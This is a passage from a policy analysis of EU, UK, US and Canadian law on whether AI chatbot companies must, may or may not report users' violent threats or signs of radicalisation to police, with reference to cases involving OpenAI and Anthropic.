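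The framework would also require companies to write, publish and follow a policy for escalating violent cases. According to the Social Science Research Council, it includes privacy protections and imposes no general duty to monitor users. Companies would be accountable for applying their policies in good faith. Publishing the policies would at least let users see the rules, something Brinsa finds missing at Anthropic.

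But the framework's threshold seems higher than OpenAI's current one. It requires a specific threat, whereas OpenAI no longer expects a user to state a target, means and timing. If OpenAI was right that the Tumbler Ridge account contained no credible and imminent planning, the framework would have left that case to the company's discretion. That may not satisfy people who think OpenAI should have reported the account to the police in June 2025.

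Dukić and colleagues put more weight on what happens before a threat becomes imminent. They want regulators to make companies document their criteria for escalating a case, record how staff assessed it, and provide routes to support as well as to further review. In the most serious cases, they call a ban without any follow-up "harm deferral rather than harm reduction". For reports to the police, they favour a narrow legal threshold of credible and imminent harm, which lawmakers would develop with clinicians, police and privacy experts.

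Their proposal suits at-risk users better than any existing process. But companies would also have to act in many more cases and on weaker evidence, with a flag triggering each additional step. Most of those flags would be false, so the early steps would have to do little harm to innocent users.

A good argument for earlier reporting is that the police may know things a chatbot company can't see in the conversation, such as that the user owns a gun, has threatened a neighbour or has already come to the attention of a school. A report that is weak by itself could be decisive when combined with these facts. Calculations of false flags leave this out. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI did not give its information to the people best placed to check it. Kaun (2026), in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, argues for action in Europe, citing a 16-year-old in Finland who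 stabbed three classmates in May 2025 after planning the attack with ChatGPT.

The civil-liberties objection is that such checks burden the people checked. Police would have to search for information about everyone reported, and a record of the report might remain even if they found nothing. A low reporting threshold could also discourage users from having the conversations in which the company hoped to notice a problem.

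OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has compared conversations with a chatbot to those with a therapist, which the law keeps confidential. In Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo replies that this confidentiality does not necessarily extend to cases of pending harm. Since the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, therapists in California have had a duty to take reasonable steps to protect a person a patient seriously threatens. The comparison therefore supports privacy for ordinary users and some duty to act on serious threats, but it gives little support for reporting somebody's opinions.

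### Which laws reach a standalone chatbot?

Most of the relevant laws were written for websites, social networks or telephone and email companies. The table shows how they apply to a chatbot that is not part of a social network.

| Law | Main rule | Does it apply to a standalone chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Hosting services must report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Unsettled |
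| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans AI that predicts crime from profiling or personality alone | Yes, but probably not to a handwritten word list |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Restricts records of beliefs and fully automated decisions | Yes |
| UK Online Safety Act | Requires services to reduce illegal content and protect children | Often not, although the government plans to extend it |
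| US Stored Communications Act | Permits disclosure to the authorities in an emergency | Unsettled, but a company can report in either case |
| Canada's federal privacy law | Permits some disclosures in emergencies and about suspected crimes | Yes |

### What European law requires and forbids

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is the closest thing in EU law to a duty to report. A hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities. The duty covers crimes that are likely to happen as well as crimes that have already happened. "Hosting" means storing information that users provide, at their request.

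A chatbot stores its users' messages, which resembles hosting, but it also writes much of the text. Dukić and colleagues conclude that the Act does not clearly extend to private one-to-one conversations with a standalone system. If a court ruled that it does, some of the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now make by choice would become mandatory in Europe.

Even then, Article 18 would rarely apply to an at-risk user, because adopting an extremist belief is not in itself a crime that threatens life. The Act also imposes no general duty to monitor users and, according to its preamble, provides no legal basis for profiling them to identify possible offences. A company that scans conversations anyway may acquire more duties, because it becomes aware of a suspicion when its staff read what the software has flagged.

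Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Such facts would probably include an explicit threat with a photograph of a gun, but not a rising score for grievance and loneliness.

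The ban has two large gaps for radicalisation. First, it covers only predictions of crime, so a company could argue that its system predicts who needs support. Second, the Act's definition of an AI system is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people. A lexicon whose makers chose every word and weight by hand may therefore fall outside the ban, while a more accurate classifier trained on examples falls under it. This is not a good reason for a company to prefer the lexicon, since the risk to the user is the same or greater.

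Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, generally prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this includes data from which such opinions or beliefs can be inferred. A flag that marks someone as possibly drawn to jihadism or the far right is data of this kind, even if the flag is wrong.

Most of the exceptions are hard to apply to AI chats. One covers information that people have "manifestly made public", which may help researchers who study open posts but not a company that scans private chats. Another allows processing to protect a person's vital interests, but only when the user is physically or legally unable to consent. A company could ask for explicit consent, but few users would agree to be scored for radicalisation. A government could also pass a law that permits the processing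 for reasons of substantial public interest. Without one of these exceptions, keeping a lasting score for each user would be hard to defend legally. Reporting a single suspected crime is easier to justify, because the GDPR's preamble treats that as a legitimate interest.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. An automatic police report would almost certainly count as such a decision, and an automatic ban might. The usual way to comply is to have a person review each flag, but the review has to be meaningful. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Human review may therefore fail to satisfy the law if the reviewer approves nearly everything a lexicon flags.

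These rules are under revision. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. The same year, Britain passed a law that relaxes its rules on automated decisions but keeps stricter limits for sensitive data, such as a person's beliefs.

Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with one another. Dukić and colleagues report that the government rejected amendments that would have created stronger duties for chatbots and instead plans to bring chatbots under the Act. Another British law already makes it an offence to withhold, without reasonable excuse, information that one knows or believes might help prevent an act of terrorism. That could apply to a company whose staff had read a plan for an attack, but it would not apply to a vague suspicion about a user's outlook.

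### Canada and the United States after the shooting

Canadian law probably did not prevent OpenAI from reporting to the authorities in June 2025. The federal privacy law lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens somebody's life, health or security. It also lets a company tell the authorities when it has reasonable grounds to believe somebody is about to break the law. OpenAI might have struggled to show that either condition was met from what it says it knew, but its stated reason for not reporting was its own threshold, not the law.

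The Canadian government responded to the disclosure by threatening to intervene, according to Reuters. The commitments in O'Leary's letter followed a meeting with four ministers, but they are not legally binding. The letter alone would not let the government stop OpenAI from raising its referral threshold again.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store people's communications from disclosing them. A company may do so if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Lawyers can dispute whether the Act covers AI chat companies, because users are communicating with the company's own software. This makes little difference to an emergency referral, because the exception would allow it even if the Act applied.

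The Act allows these reports but does not require them. Federal law does require online companies to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. The contrast with about 200 police referrals a quarter partly reflects how common each problem is and how it is detected. Hash-matching can identify known illegal images with very few errors, but it can't be used to detect a user's intentions.

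A legal duty to search every conversation would also raise a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and American courts can treat a private company as the government's agent if it searches on official orders. A court might then throw out the evidence. Voluntary monitoring mostly avoids this problem, which is a practical reason to reject a general monitoring duty, as the New York University framework does.

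Several recent state laws require companies to use "evidence-based" methods to detect users who express suicidal thoughts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* warns that "evidence-based" is poorly defined, that indirect expressions of suicidal thinking are hard to detect, and that these requirements can conflict with privacy rules.

A similar law on radicalisation would be even harder to obey. Clinicians have spent decades developing questionnaires for suicide risk, but researchers have not yet agreed on a definition of radicalisation or validated a method for detecting it in a chat.

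Some lawmakers want to extend the duties from suicide to violence. An analysis for the California Assembly describes the PAUSE Act, a bill that would require companies that run companion chatbots to respond to statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others. The chatbot would have to display a warning that encourages the user to seek human support and gives the 988 number. This is a cautious design, since the first response to a mistaken flag is an on-screen message. But the bill would do nothing for a user who has begun to radicalise but has not yet expressed an intent to harm.

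The Florida case may test a different part of the law. Florida's statute on written threats covers messages sent in a way that lets another person view them. The woman wrote to a chatbot, and the sheriff's office learned of it only because Anthropic's staff could read the conversation. Her lawyers could argue that she had threatened nobody, and prosecutors could answer that Anthropic had told her in its policies that other people might see what she wrote. If the prosecutors are right, whether a private chat can be a crime depends partly on whether the company monitors its chats.
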